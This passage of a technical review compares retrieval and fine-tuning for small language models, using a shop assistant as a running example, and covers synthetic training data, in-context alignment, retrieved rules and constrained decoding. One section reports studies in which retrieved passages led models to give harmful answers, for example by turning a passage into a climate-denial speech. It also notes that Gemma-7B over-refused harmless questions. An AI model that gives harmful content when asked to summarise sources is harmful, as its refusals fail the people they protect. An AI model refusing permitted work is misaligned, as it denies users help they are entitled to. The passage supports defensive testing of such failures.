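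Most of the improvement came from the amount of text. Simple rephrasing at the same scale reached 86.9%, and the seven prompts had already reached 87.7% with 22 million tokens. The 200 original passages total only about 30,000 tokens, so they would all fit in a single prompt for most current small models.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, compared this kind of training with a full retrieval system. Half of their training text was questions with explained answers, and half was documents, each rewritten to focus on a particular question. They suspected that a model learns facts from the documents, and that the questions mainly train it to recall them. In support of this, adding questions about medical records helped a model learn a set of stories. They also added about 10% ordinary web text to limit forgetting, and named the source in each training text because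 early runs without these labels were less accurate.

The table gives accuracy in percent for two 8-billion-parameter models on stories (QuALITY), medical records (LongHealth) and company reports (FinanceBench).

| Test | Model | Retrieval | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Llama 3.1 | 65.3 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| QuALITY | Qwen3 | 69.2 | 70.1 | 73.6 |
| LongHealth | Llama 3.1 | 70.0 | 71.2 | 80.3 |
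| LongHealth | Qwen3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 82.3 |
| FinanceBench | Llama 3.1 | 48.0 | 52.6 | 54.3 |
| FinanceBench | Qwen3 | 58.8 | 55.5 | 60.2 |

Training beat retrieval in five of the six cases, even though the retrieval system was a strong one that used reranking. But the leads were small. FinanceBench has only 150 questions, so training's 4.6-point lead with Llama amounts to about seven questions. Combining the two methods gave the best results in every case.

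### What happens below 2 billion parameters

Smaller models need more synthetic text to learn the same facts. Han and colleagues estimated how much Qwen3 models would need to match retrieval on the stories: 102 times the original text for the 14B model, 142 times for the 8B, 177 times for the 4B and 813 times for the 1.7B. They extrapolated these figures from curves fitted to runs of up to 88 million tokens, about 50 times the original.

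A direct test on smaller models comes from Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*. Their method starts from the fact that developers usually make a chat model by training a "base" model to follow instructions. Training the chat model on new documents can damage that ability. Bhushan and colleagues instead train a LoRA update Δ on the base model and add it to the chat model's weights:

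θ* = θ_chat + αΔ

α, a number between 0 and 1, controls how much of the new knowledge to add. The training text was an IBM technical manual plus generated questions and answers totaling about half the manual's length. Another language model graded the answers, and the table gives the percentage it accepted.

| Model | Retrieval | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40.7 | 25.4 | 48.9 |
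| SmolLM2-1.7B | 39.3 | 24.5 | 46.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.8 | 73.8 | 86.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.4 | 72.2 | 80.2 |

Retrieval was about 15 points ahead on the two smallest models, while training was slightly ahead on the larger two. Training's two-point lead on Mistral is within the margin of error. On ten QuALITY articles, Mistral scored 25.8% with training and 50.4% with retrieval. This may be because those articles were rewritten far less than the stories in the study by Han and colleagues.

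Synthetic text can also teach the wrong emphasis. For one article about AI, a generator wrote several questions about short-term risks and only one about long-term risks. Models trained mainly on such questions tended to give the short-term answer when asked about the long term, even when a retrieved passage contained the right answer. A shop that trained on generated questions would need to check that they covered its other products as well as its bestsellers.

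### Does the older verdict still hold?

A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters can learn a small, stable collection of documents about as well as it can look it up, if the owner generates enough training text. The older view that retrieval works better is therefore out of date as a general rule, though it is still common. *How To Train Your World Model* (2026) describes "widespread agreement" that retrieval is the more effective way to acquire knowledge, and cites Ovadia and Soudani.

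This conclusion holds for models below 2 billion parameters. For models of intermediate size, such as the 4B models that suit a phone, the main evidence is an extrapolated curve.

Retrieval also works better for large collections of facts. When Lin, Berges and colleagues added 4 and then 16 times as many Wikipedia articles to the training set, the model recalled substantially fewer of the original facts. A higher learning rate and much more general text fixed this. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of rewritten Wikipedia, which raised its score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, from 7.3% to 23.5%. That beat a 405-billion-parameter Llama model, but it is still low for facts that a search could find.

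The 66.3% from Lin, Berges and colleagues' smaller experiment matched the 65.9% that the untrained model scored with the right articles in its prompt, but this was a base model without instruction training. A 70B chat model scored 90.6% with the same articles. They acknowledge that a substantial gap to retrieval remains.

Retrieval also has side effects, as Pandey's results on known answers suggested. Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues found that retrieval often lowered performance on unrelated control questions more than training did (*Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, 2025).

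### A price list that changes every week

On Monday the shop cuts the price of the K2 from £34 to £29. With retrieval, an employee edits one sentence and updates the index, and the next search returns the new price. The shop can check the change by asking about the K2 and reading the passage it retrieves. It can also search the datastore for "£34" to find old copies of the price, for instance in a promotion or a saved reply. The model may still misread the passage, but the shop can then see that the passage itself was correct.

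*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), an experiment with a catalogue of live events, gives these as reasons for choosing retrieval over fine-tuning. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) likewise notes that knowledge in weights is expensive to update and hard to trace to a source.

If the shop has trained the prices into its model, it could continue training on texts that give the new price. The model may then reliably complete "The K2 kettle costs" with "£29". But it learned the old price from hundreds of sentences last week, and a customer who asks "Is the K2 under £30?" may still get a "no". The rewritings also contained conclusions, such as "The K2 costs more than the K1", which may be false at the new price. Correcting the price in one wording doesn't guarantee that the model will stop using the old one in other wordings, for the same reason that learning a fact in one wording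 doesn't teach the model the others. Tang and colleagues list rapidly changing knowledge among the cases they did not test.

The shop can avoid this problem if it keeps its prices in a LoRA adapter. Each week it deletes the old adapter and trains a new one on the original model, which never saw last week's list. Computing power need not be the obstacle. Han and colleagues estimate the number of operations as

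C ≈ 2MD + 6ND

where M is the size of the generator, N the size of the trained model and D the number of synthetic tokens. Suppose the price list has 10,000 tokens and the shop trains an 8B model on 142 times as much text, written by a 70B model. C is then about 2.7 × 10¹⁷, or a little over two minutes at the peak speed they assume for one Nvidia H100 processor. A real run would take longer, and a list of prices may need more rewriting than a story.

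Checking the result is harder because the shop has no stored sentence to inspect and has to question the model instead. Testing 500 products with ten wordings each takes 5,000 questions every week.

If the shop stops selling the K2, it can remove the passage about the K2, but the search may then return the one about the K1 instead. Replacing the passage with a sentence saying that the shop no longer sells the K2 works better. For something that must disappear completely, such as a customer's address, the shop has to delete the passage, its index entry and any copies.

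A fact stored in a model's weights has no separate entry that an owner can delete. Knowledge-editing methods try to locate and change single facts, but Tang and colleagues distinguish this from learning a whole collection of related facts. Deleting the adapter removes an unwanted fact it learned, but also everything else in it. The models in *Co-LMLM* (2026) learn during their original training to keep facts in an editable memory outside the weights. An owner can't add this ability to an existing model through fine-tuning alone.

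### Where training has the advantage

Fine-tuning makes sense when a device has no room for a search system. The search models and longer prompts need more space than the text, which is rarely a problem because even a long price list takes up less space than a photograph. Han and colleagues used an 8B encoder and an 8B reranker, which together had twice as many parameters as the model that answered the questions. But BM25 needs no extra model, and a small encoder may be good enough. The case for fine-tuning is also limited because the devices with the least room run the smallest models, which are the worst at learning facts.

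Training also helps when almost every answer depends on the same large body of knowledge, such as a 300-page manual for a repair assistant. If the knowledge fits on a page, the shop can put that page in every prompt instead. Training gives the model some background to fall back on when the search misses the right passage. On questions about the IBM manual where the search did so, Bhushan and colleagues used training to raise Mistral's accuracy from 54.2% to 79.3%.

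The evidence is less clear for questions that combine many facts. If the shop's owner asks what customers complain about most, no single message holds the answer, and a search for the top five messages will return only five complaints. Training on the whole collection could help, because the rewritten texts can connect facts from different places. Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 609 articles and asked questions that draw on several of them. The model's accuracy without the articles rose from 60.9% to 86.6%, but the study didn't compare this with retrieval.

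*Synthesize-on-Graph* (2025) made that comparison, using Llama-3-8B on questions of this kind. Training and retrieval brought similar gains, with retrieval marginally ahead, and using both was worse than using either alone. In a small pilot in *CRMA* (2026), however, fine-tuned small models did better than a retrieval system that used the much stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash on questions that required inferences from someone's personal notes. On FinanceBench, where many questions require calculation or reasoning, the 8B model that Lin, Berges and colleagues trained scored 26.8%, compared with 44.4% for the untrained model with the right documents in its prompt.

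Some of these questions need neither retrieval nor fine-tuning. To find out how many kettles cost less than £30, the shop can run a database query and give the model the result.

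## Can retrieved text change manner, preferences and refusals?

Text in the prompt can change a small model's manner and improve its decisions, and training can supply facts if the owner generates enough text. It is therefore too simple to say, as people who build these systems often do, that retrieval changes what a model knows and training changes how it behaves. Training still has the advantage for a style that must last through a whole conversation. Retrieved text can also change behaviour in unwanted ways, as some models answer harmful questions more often with passages in the prompt.

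### What makes a chat model sound like one

A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question by repeating it or adding another. If the training that turns it into a chat model mainly teaches a manner of responding, the right text in the prompt might replace that training.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured what the training changes. They had Llama-2-7B-Chat answer 1,000 requests, always taking the most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked where it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and second or third at another 14.5%. Many of the remaining tokens set the tone or structure of the answer, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". The models differed most at the start of an answer.

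These results fit the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues had proposed earlier that year. According to this hypothesis, a model gets its knowledge and abilities from its original training, and later training mostly selects a style of answering. But a few tokens can determine what the rest of an answer contains, so an answer that starts with "sorry" will probably end very differently from one that starts with "Here". The test also gave the base model the chat model's opening words, so it doesn't show that the base model would have started well by itself.

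### Three examples instead of training

Lin and colleagues then tried to produce the same manner with a prompt, a method they called URIAL. The prompt describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and gives three questions with carefully written answers. The answers are friendly, often list the main points, and end with a short summary. One question is a request for help with something harmful, and its answer explains the ethical problem and suggests something better. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and the same for every request.

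For comparison, they also tried retrieved examples. An embedding search found the most similar instructions in a collection of 800,000, and a program put them in the prompt with their answers. GPT-4 rated the replies to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including helpfulness and clarity. ChatGPT rated safety on another 200 requests, which were harmful. These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

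| Version | Helpfulness | Safety | Average of six ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no examples | 3.05 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Base model, plain fixed examples | 3.32 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Base model, retrieved examples | 3.98 | 2.17 | 3.72 |
| Base model, URIAL with three examples | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Base model, URIAL with eight examples | 4.08 | 4.97 | 4.37 |
| Chat model | 4.10 | 5.00 | 4.47 |

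Retrieved examples worked better than plain fixed ones but worse than URIAL's three well-written ones. Safety accounts for more than half of the gap between retrieval and URIAL. One possible reason is that searching for requests similar to a harmful one can return examples in which the model complies, whereas URIAL always includes an example of how to handle such a request. On the other five ratings, retrieval averaged 4.03 and URIAL 4.34.

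Mistral-7B scored 4.63 with URIAL, compared with 4.44 for the developer's instruction-tuned version. URIAL's examples imitate ChatGPT's style, which the GPT judge may favour because it comes from the same company. However, human raters agreed with the judge in 87.8% of pairwise comparisons.

For the shop, this suggests keeping a few example replies in every prompt to set the manner and using search to find the policy and prices.

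### The follow-up question

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more models and found larger gaps. They used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores a model's replies to a question and a follow-up, each from 1 to 10.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B, first reply | Llama-3.1-8B, second reply | Mistral-7B-v0.2, first reply | Mistral-7B-v0.2, second reply |
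|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no examples | 6.25 | 5.17 | 6.52 | 5.68 |
| URIAL | 6.95 | 5.31 | 6.99 | 5.55 |
| URIAL with follow-ups in its examples | 7.31 | 6.44 | 7.18 | 5.68 |
| URIAL with three extra examples that have follow-ups | 7.22 | 6.71 | 7.20 | 6.31 |
| Developer's chat model | 8.27 | 7.73 | 8.06 | 7.21 |

For Llama, URIAL closed about a third of the gap to the chat model on the first reply but only 5% of it on the second. Zhao and colleagues suspected this was because URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions. Adding follow-up questions to the examples helped, but Llama's second reply still scored about a point lower than the chat model's.

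Some of URIAL's apparent success came from the decoding settings. Lin and colleagues set the temperature to zero and penalised repetition, and the base models answered fairly well with these settings even without any examples. The chat version of Mistral scored about the same across all the decoding settings Zhao and colleagues tried, which is a practical advantage of training.

They also altered the examples to see which parts mattered. With the questions removed, Llama's first reply scored 6.83, almost the same as with complete examples. When they paired each question with the answer to another, the score fell to 5.69 with three examples and 2.13 with six. Answers from a different kind of task also did badly. In a separate test on Mistral, the written description of a good assistant made little difference.

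A base model therefore seems to pick up its style from the answers in its prompt, and badly matched examples can be worse than none. This is a risk for a shop that retrieves old replies automatically. Adding more examples doesn't reliably fix this, because only high-quality examples helped, and the benefit levelled off after 10 to 30.

The developers' chat models were trained on far more data than a prompt can hold, so Zhao and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison. They used the same question-and-answer pairs, from 3 to 4,000 of them, either as examples in the prompt or for fine-tuning. With good data, the two methods did about equally well on the first reply. Fine-tuning was clearly better on the second reply, where the model did worse with examples in the prompt than with none.

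Most owners start from a chat model, which can already hold a conversation and so needs less adjustment than a base model. In AxBench, a written instruction matched the best fine-tuning method on Gemma-2-2B, but the test covered only single replies, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts over a conversation.

### The case for training on style

Some styles are hard to describe in an instruction. A company's way of writing may depend on sentence length, headings, the order of information and hundreds of word choices. A model can learn these by training on a large collection of documents, without anyone listing them.

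passo.uno's *Fine-tuning an LLM to write docs like it's 1995* (2026) is a blogger's account of doing this at home with old Microsoft manuals. The manuals date from 1977 to 2005 and contain over 37 million words. The blogger cut them into 192,456 training examples and used a memory-saving form of LoRA to train several versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, some on all the examples and some on about 40,000. The adapters took about a day and $50 to train.

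Each version then received three requests. It had to document a standard C function, document an invented Windows function for connecting to Wi-Fi, and write a 1990s Microsoft-style explanation of REST APIs, which programs use to communicate over the web.

For the C function, the original models wrote a modern web-style page, while the fine-tuned ones used the headings and layout of an old manual. For REST APIs, the original Qwen wrote a modern essay and labelled it "1990s style". The Qwen version trained on all the examples explained them convincingly in the old style, although most of the manuals predate REST APIs.

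The results were uneven. The fine-tuned Llama explained REST APIs in marketing prose, and one Qwen version included material about a different protocol. A Llama base model trained on the manuals answered none of the three requests and produced long stretches of garbled manual text. The evidence is also weak because there were only three requests and the responses were not scored. The article's two tables are inconsistent about how one Qwen version handled the invented function.

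The blogger chose fine-tuning over retrieval because the aim was a style rather than facts, but did not test retrieval. Putting two or three pages from the manuals in the prompt might have worked nearly as well. Fine-tuning is easier to justify when the prompt has no room for good examples or the style has to last over many turns of conversation.

Style training risks the context confusion described earlier, because the shop's old replies contain decisions as well as a style. The shop could reduce this risk by leaving refund decisions out of the training replies, but it would still have to test for the confusion.

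### Weights for facts and text for style?

In *Neurosymbolic LoRA*, Wang, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that changing weights is better for adding facts and editing text is better for controlling style, which is the reverse of the common saying. Their method trains a model with LoRA and switches to editing text when training stops helping.

To decide when to switch, they track how much the loss on each example changes between one pass through the data and the next:

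C = (Lₜ − Lₜ₋₁) / Lₜ₋₁

If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.5, C is −0.25 and training is working. If it falls from 1.00 to 0.99, C is −0.01 and training has almost stalled. When training stalls on an example that the model still gets wrong, GPT-4o makes up to three attempts to rewrite the question, and training continues with the new wording. The method considers about 10% of the examples for rewriting in each pass.

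On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.6% before training, 74.5% with LoRA alone and 80.4% with LoRA and rewriting. On a test of clinical claims, the corresponding scores were 58.3%, 63.2% and 67.9%.

However, the rule for choosing which examples to rewrite contributed little. Rewriting a random 10% raised Llama's GSM8K score to 78.8%, so most of the gain came from the rewriting itself. With Phi-3-mini, a smaller model, the full method barely improved on LoRA alone (80.61% versus 80.60%).

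The experiments also don't test the claim about style, because every score measures accuracy. Manner may have influenced those scores, though. The evaluation cut answers off at 256 tokens, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B tends to reason at length before it answers. It scored 9.2% on GSM8K before training, 16.9% with LoRA and 42.2% with rewriting. Part of this rise may have come from learning to finish within the limit. If so, training changed the model's manner, which fits the usual saying.

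The rewritten questions also become training data, so the owner still has to change the weights. But better wording can make a training set more useful. Wang and colleagues trained a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the rewritten questions, and it scored 76.0% on GSM8K, compared with 70.4% after training on the originals.

### Adapting to individual customers

One customer of the shop wants short answers, another wants each step explained, and a third has asked for replies in Welsh. The shop could retrieve each customer's record and put the relevant parts in the prompt, or train a separate LoRA adapter for each customer and load the right one when a message arrives.

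Retrieval suits preferences that customers have stated. If a customer asks for replies in Welsh, one line in her record is enough. The shop can show her that line, and she can correct it.

Unstated preferences are harder, because the model has to infer them from earlier messages. Most customers write to a shop only a few times. Five messages fit easily in a prompt but are very little to train on; even the small Gemma run described earlier used 72 examples per concept. The comparison by Zhao and colleagues suggests that with so little data, prompt examples and fine-tuning would produce about equally good first replies, but fine-tuning would produce better later ones. This evidence is indirect, because their examples were general instructions rather than one person's history.

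An adapter makes more sense for someone who writes a lot, such as the owner of a personal writing assistant, but even they may not have enough text. The writer at passo.uno judged that a blog of about 100,000 words was not enough to train a model to write in the blogger's style.

With either method, using a customer's history can lead the assistant to imitate its own brusque or mistaken replies, because the history includes them. With retrieval, the shop can avoid this by storing preferences separately and leaving out the old conversations.

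### Guidelines written from past mistakes

In *RIMRULE*, Gao, Yao and colleagues (2026) developed a way to write guidelines automatically from a model's failures and retrieve them for similar tasks. They tested it on tool use, where a model chooses which programs to call and what inputs to give them.

A model first attempts a set of training tasks. Whenever it fails, a program saves the model's steps along with the correct ones. A language model compares the two, finds the original mistake and writes a general if-then rule. In one case, a model asked a tool for someone's maternal grandfather and got no result. The new rule was to look up such relationships one step at a time, so the model would first find the mother and then her father. The shop's assistant might need a similar rule to find a customer's number before asking for the delivery date of her order. The system keeps a rule only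 if it improves the model's performance on the task that led to it.

This produces many rules that overlap or are too specific. To choose a smaller set H, Gao and colleagues minimise

cost(H) = α Σ ℓ(r) − [k ln(k / n) + (n − k) ln(1 − k / n)]

The first part is the sum of the rules' lengths ℓ(r), weighted by α. The second part depends on k, the number of the n past failures that the rules correct. If the rules correct 80 of 100 failures, the second part is 50.0. If the program removes a rule and the rest correct only 78, the second part rises to 52.7. Suppose the removed rule has a length of eight. If α is 0.25, the program keeps the rule, because removing it would lower the first part by only 2.0 and raise the second by 2.7. If α is 0.5, removing it would lower the first part by 4.0, so the program deletes it.

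Oddly, the second part of the formula is also zero if the rules correct nothing. The researchers say this causes no trouble in practice because the search starts from rules that already work well and changes them one at a time.

To retrieve rules for a new task, a model describes the task using fixed categories, such as its subject and the type of tool. The system discards rules for unavailable tools, ranks the rest by similarity and puts the top few in the prompt as ordinary sentences. This method scored about two percentage points higher than an embedding search over the rules' original wording.

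The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of Llama 3.2 3B on the ToolHop and BFCL benchmarks. The "new tools" columns cover tools that did not appear in the training tasks.

| Method | ToolHop, random tasks | ToolHop, new tools | BFCL, random tasks | BFCL, new tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5 | 35.1 | 50.1 | 45.0 |
| Retrieved examples | 29.9 | 37.9 | 54.5 | 46.6 |
| Retrieved rules | 31.1 | 43.1 | 56.6 | 48.5 |
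| LoRA | 43.8 | 38.5 | 65.0 | 58.7 |
| LoRA and retrieved rules | 50.0 | 45.1 | 68.6 | 62.7 |

Retrieved rules beat retrieved examples in all four columns, but LoRA alone beat rules alone in three of them. The exception was ToolHop with new tools, where rules led by 4.6 points, which is only about two of the test's 51 questions.

Combining fine-tuning with retrieved rules gave the best results everywhere. The rules added an average of 5.7 points to the original model and 5.1 points to the fine-tuned one, so they seem to correct mistakes that fine-tuning doesn't fix. An owner who has already fine-tuned a small model therefore still has reason to add them.

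Rules also need little data. The system produced four rules from 90 training tasks in another part of BFCL. They raised accuracy from 55.2% to 62.1% on 60 random tasks and from 46.0% to 60.0% on 50 tasks with new tools.

An owner can also keep the rules when changing models. Rules written from Llama's mistakes raised GPT-4o's accuracy on BFCL from 71.6% to 75.6%, though its accuracy on ToolHop fell from 58.1% to 57.4%.

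Tool use differs from following a shop's policy because each training task came with the correct steps, whereas a shop's staff may disagree on the right reply to an angry customer. The model can also ignore a retrieved rule, so the surrounding program should enforce any rule that must never fail, such as the 30-day limit.

### Retrieved passages can weaken refusals

People can use retrieved text to change a model's behaviour deliberately, so it could also change behaviour by accident. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested this in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* with eleven models and 5,592 harmful questions from nine datasets. The models answered either without passages or with the top five Wikipedia paragraphs from a BM25 search and an instruction to use only those paragraphs. The safety classifier Llama Guard 2 labelled the answers.

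Eight of the eleven models behaved very differently when given retrieved passages, and unsafe answers became much more common. For Llama-3-8B, they rose from 0.3% to 9.2% and spread from seven of the 16 risk categories to all of them. Allowing the models to use their own knowledge as well made almost no difference.

Wikipedia contains some dangerous information, so the researchers checked whether the passages caused the unsafe answers. Two models judged each passage, and the researchers counted it as unsafe only if both classified it as unsafe. For 94.7% of the questions, all five passages were safe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for nine of the models tested.

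| Model | No passages | Safe passages | At least one unsafe passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 8.7 | 19.9 | 60.3 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |

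Unsafe passages made unsafe answers far more likely, but they were rare. For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate is

0.947 × 7.9 + 0.053 × 31.5 = 7.5 + 1.7 = 9.2%

So about four in five of its unsafe answers came with safe passages.

Being small doesn't explain the effect, because the rates with safe passages are similar for Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, and higher for GPT-4o. Gemma-7B looks like a safe small model, but it was poor at using passages in general. It refused 22.2% of harmless questions that the passages could answer, while every other model refused less than 5%.

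### How a safe passage can lead to an unsafe answer

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed safe passages and noticed two patterns. Some models used the information for a different purpose. For example, one passage explained why people deny climate change and how to respond to them, and a model used it to write a speech promoting denial. In other cases, a model did not follow the instruction to use only the passages and added harmful details from its training that it had not given when answering without passages.

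The researchers suspect that safety training doesn't carry over well to this kind of task. A model learns to refuse harmful questions asked on their own, but it may treat a request to summarise sources as a reading exercise and try to be helpful. Even one passage noticeably changed some models' behaviour, and adding more tended to raise the rate of unsafe answers.

But the prompts with passages used a different instruction, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the passages from the effect of being told to answer from them. It also didn't test irrelevant passages, which would have shown whether a longer prompt is enough to weaken refusals.

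### When the passages contain the answer

RAG-Safety-Bench includes that test. Indira Saravanan and Fraser gave each model 346 harmful questions in four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. A response counted as harmful if at least two of three safety classifiers flagged it.

All five models gave harmful answers most often when the documents contained the answer. With related documents that did not contain it, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave harmful answers about as often as they did without documents, or less often. Phi's rate was low but slightly higher than without documents. Only Qwen was still clearly more harmful with related documents than with none.

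The table gives another measure of how much the documents helped: the percentage of replies that contained the harmful information the question asked for. The classifiers flagged fewer replies than this, so the percentages are not rates of harm.

| Model | No documents | Answer included | Related documents | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |
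| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |

When the prompt contained the answer to a harmful question, Qwen2.5-7B gave that answer in 82.9% of cases. Its score on harmless questions with a supporting passage was about the same, at 82.4%, so it seems to have treated both kinds of question alike. Llama-3.1-8B read passages about as well but gave the harmful answer only 41.3% of the time. Anyone who picks a small model for its reading skill should therefore test its refusals separately.

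Random documents led to the fewest harmful answers, so a longer prompt alone doesn't seem to cause the problem. But a low rate doesn't always mean the safeguards are good. Indira Saravanan and Fraser distinguish between a model that is unwilling to answer and one that can't find the answer in its documents. The second kind may answer once the search finds the right page.

### Where the two studies disagree

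Both studies found that documents containing dangerous information are the greatest risk, and that a model that refuses without documents may not refuse with them. They also found that the safest models without documents are usually among the safest with them. Qwen2.5-7B is again an exception. It was the third safest of five models without documents but the least safe with documents that contained the answer or covered the same topic.

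An and colleagues found that related but harmless documents made most models less safe, including Llama-3-8B. But Indira Saravanan and Fraser found no such drop in safety in three of their five models, including the newer Llama-3.1-8B.

The type of question may explain much of this. RAG-Safety-Bench contains only requests for information and leaves out specialist advice and requests to write harmful content. The earlier study includes requests for unlicensed legal advice, tailored financial advice and disinformation. A model doesn't need a specific fact to write a misleading speech and can use any passage on the subject, so it is harder to say which documents are harmless for such requests.

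The labels may also explain some of the difference between the two studies' results. An and colleagues called a passage unsafe only if two judges agreed, so some of their safe passages may have contained useful details. The studies also tested different models and judged the answers with different classifiers. The later results make it less likely that harmless documents weaken refusals in general, but they don't rule it out for advice and writing tasks, or for models like Qwen2.5-7B.

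### Protecting refusals in a retrieval system

The shop can reduce the main risk by checking what it puts in the datastore. A repair manual that explains how a kettle's safety cut-out works could help a customer disable it, so the shop can keep the manual for its technicians and leave it out of the assistant's search. Checking everything is practical for a few hundred product documents, but not for a copy of Wikipedia.

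The shop should also test refusals with passages in the prompt, because a developer's safety scores usually come from questions without passages. It can run the same set of questions the assistant should refuse without passages, with its ordinary search results, and with a passage that contains the answer. If the assistant refuses reliably only in the first two cases, its refusals depend on the search never returning such a passage, and the shop also needs a filter on the finished replies.

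A passage affects only the requests that retrieve it, unlike damage from fine-tuning. If the shop finds that one document leads to bad answers, it can remove that document the same day.

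## How do rules restrict what a model can write?

Text in the prompt makes some outputs more likely, but a model may still not follow it. Constrained decoding blocks outputs that break the required format, so every finished record has the right form, even if the model has only 600 million parameters, though the content can still be wrong. Small models often answer less accurately in a strict format, but recent experiments suggest that most of the loss comes from the request for the format and the lack of room to reason.

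### From a schema to a list of tokens

Suppose the shop writes its refund record in JSON, a common text notation for data, and adds a field for the number of days since delivery:

`{"decision":"credit","days":41}`

The shop describes the permitted records in a schema. Each record must contain two fields, "decision" and then "days", without spaces. "decision" must be "refund", "credit" or "ask", and "days" must be a whole number.

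*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) outlines how a program converts the schema into a regular expression, a pattern that matches every permitted record and nothing else, and then compiles the pattern into a finite-state machine. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) defines such a machine as a set of states, an alphabet, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a table that gives the next state for each state and character. A record is valid if its characters lead from the start state to an accepting state.

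A finite-state machine can't track brackets with no limit on nesting depth, so it can't check JSON in general or most programming languages. These need a grammar and a parser that stores which brackets are open. But a schema limits the nesting, and *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) notes that a state machine is then enough.

The machine reads characters, while the model writes tokens, and the two don't line up. One token may be `":"`, which ends a field name, adds the colon and starts the value. Another may be "cred", which is only part of a value. The program therefore runs every token in the vocabulary through the machine from every state and lists the ones that get through. It does this once per schema. While the model writes, the program looks up the list for the current state and changes the probability of each token x to

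P′(x) = P(x) / Z if x is on the list, and 0 otherwise

Z is the total probability of the listed tokens, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. This step, called masking, changes the output probabilities directly, as kNN-LM does, but it uses rules instead of stored text.

Here is how the assistant might write the shop's record:

| Text so far | Model's first choice | Permitted next tokens | Token written |
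|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `Sure` | `{` or `{"` | `{"` |
| `{"` | `decision` | `decision` or its first letters | `decision` |
| `{"decision` | `":"` | `"`, `":` or `":"` | `":"` |
| `{"decision":"` | `store` | `refund`, `credit`, `ask` or their first letters | `credit` |
| `{"decision":"credit` | `","` | `"`, `",` or `","` | `","` |
| `{"decision":"credit","` | `days` | `days` or its first letters | `days` |
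| `{"decision":"credit","days` | `":` | `"` or `":` | `":` |
| `{"decision":"credit","days":` | `41` | digits | `41` |
| `{"decision":"credit","days":41` | `}` | more digits or `}` | `}` |

In the fourth row, suppose the model gives "store" a probability of 0.50, "credit" 0.24, "refund" 0.12 and "ask" 0.04, and the other 0.10 goes to forbidden tokens. Z is then 0.40, and the new probabilities are 0.60 for "credit", 0.30 for "refund" and 0.10 for "ask".

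After "credit", the text `","days":` has to follow, so the program can add it without running the model for each token. *SGLang* (2023) uses this shortcut to save time. However, *Grammar-as-a-Drafter* (2026) points out that a grammar fixes the text but not how it divides into tokens, and a different division can change the values the model writes next. A related problem arises when fixed text ends in the middle of a word. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) describes a remedy called token healing, in which the program removes the last token and the model generates new text that must start with the removed characters.

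### What the guarantee covers

If the machine reaches an accepting state, the record has the required form. Chavan (2026) tested this in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, using five small models and 14 tasks, such as copying a receipt's details into a record. The table shows the percentage of valid records and their average content score, without constraints and with XGrammar, a popular masking program.

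| Model | Valid, free | Valid, constrained | Content, free | Content, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9 | 100 | 87.1 | 94.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6 | 100 | 77.1 | 98.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.6 | 100 | 77.7 | 99.1 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9 | 100 | 92.9 | 100 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The content improved partly because some errors were only in the data type. Two of the models wrote a price as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number, and masking forced them to write 4.98 instead.

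There were so few tasks that each one changes the validity score by about seven points, and the content scoring was lenient. One task asked for a web search and an email. Under XGrammar, Llama-3.2-1B got full marks for an email that read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." because the scoring checked only that the field was present. Qwen3-0.6B left out the email, which the schema allowed because it required only one action.

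The shop's schema has similar gaps. It accepts "refund" on day 41, just as it accepts "credit". It also accepts 410 days, because another digit may always follow "41". To catch these errors, the shop needs a program that checks the record against its order database.

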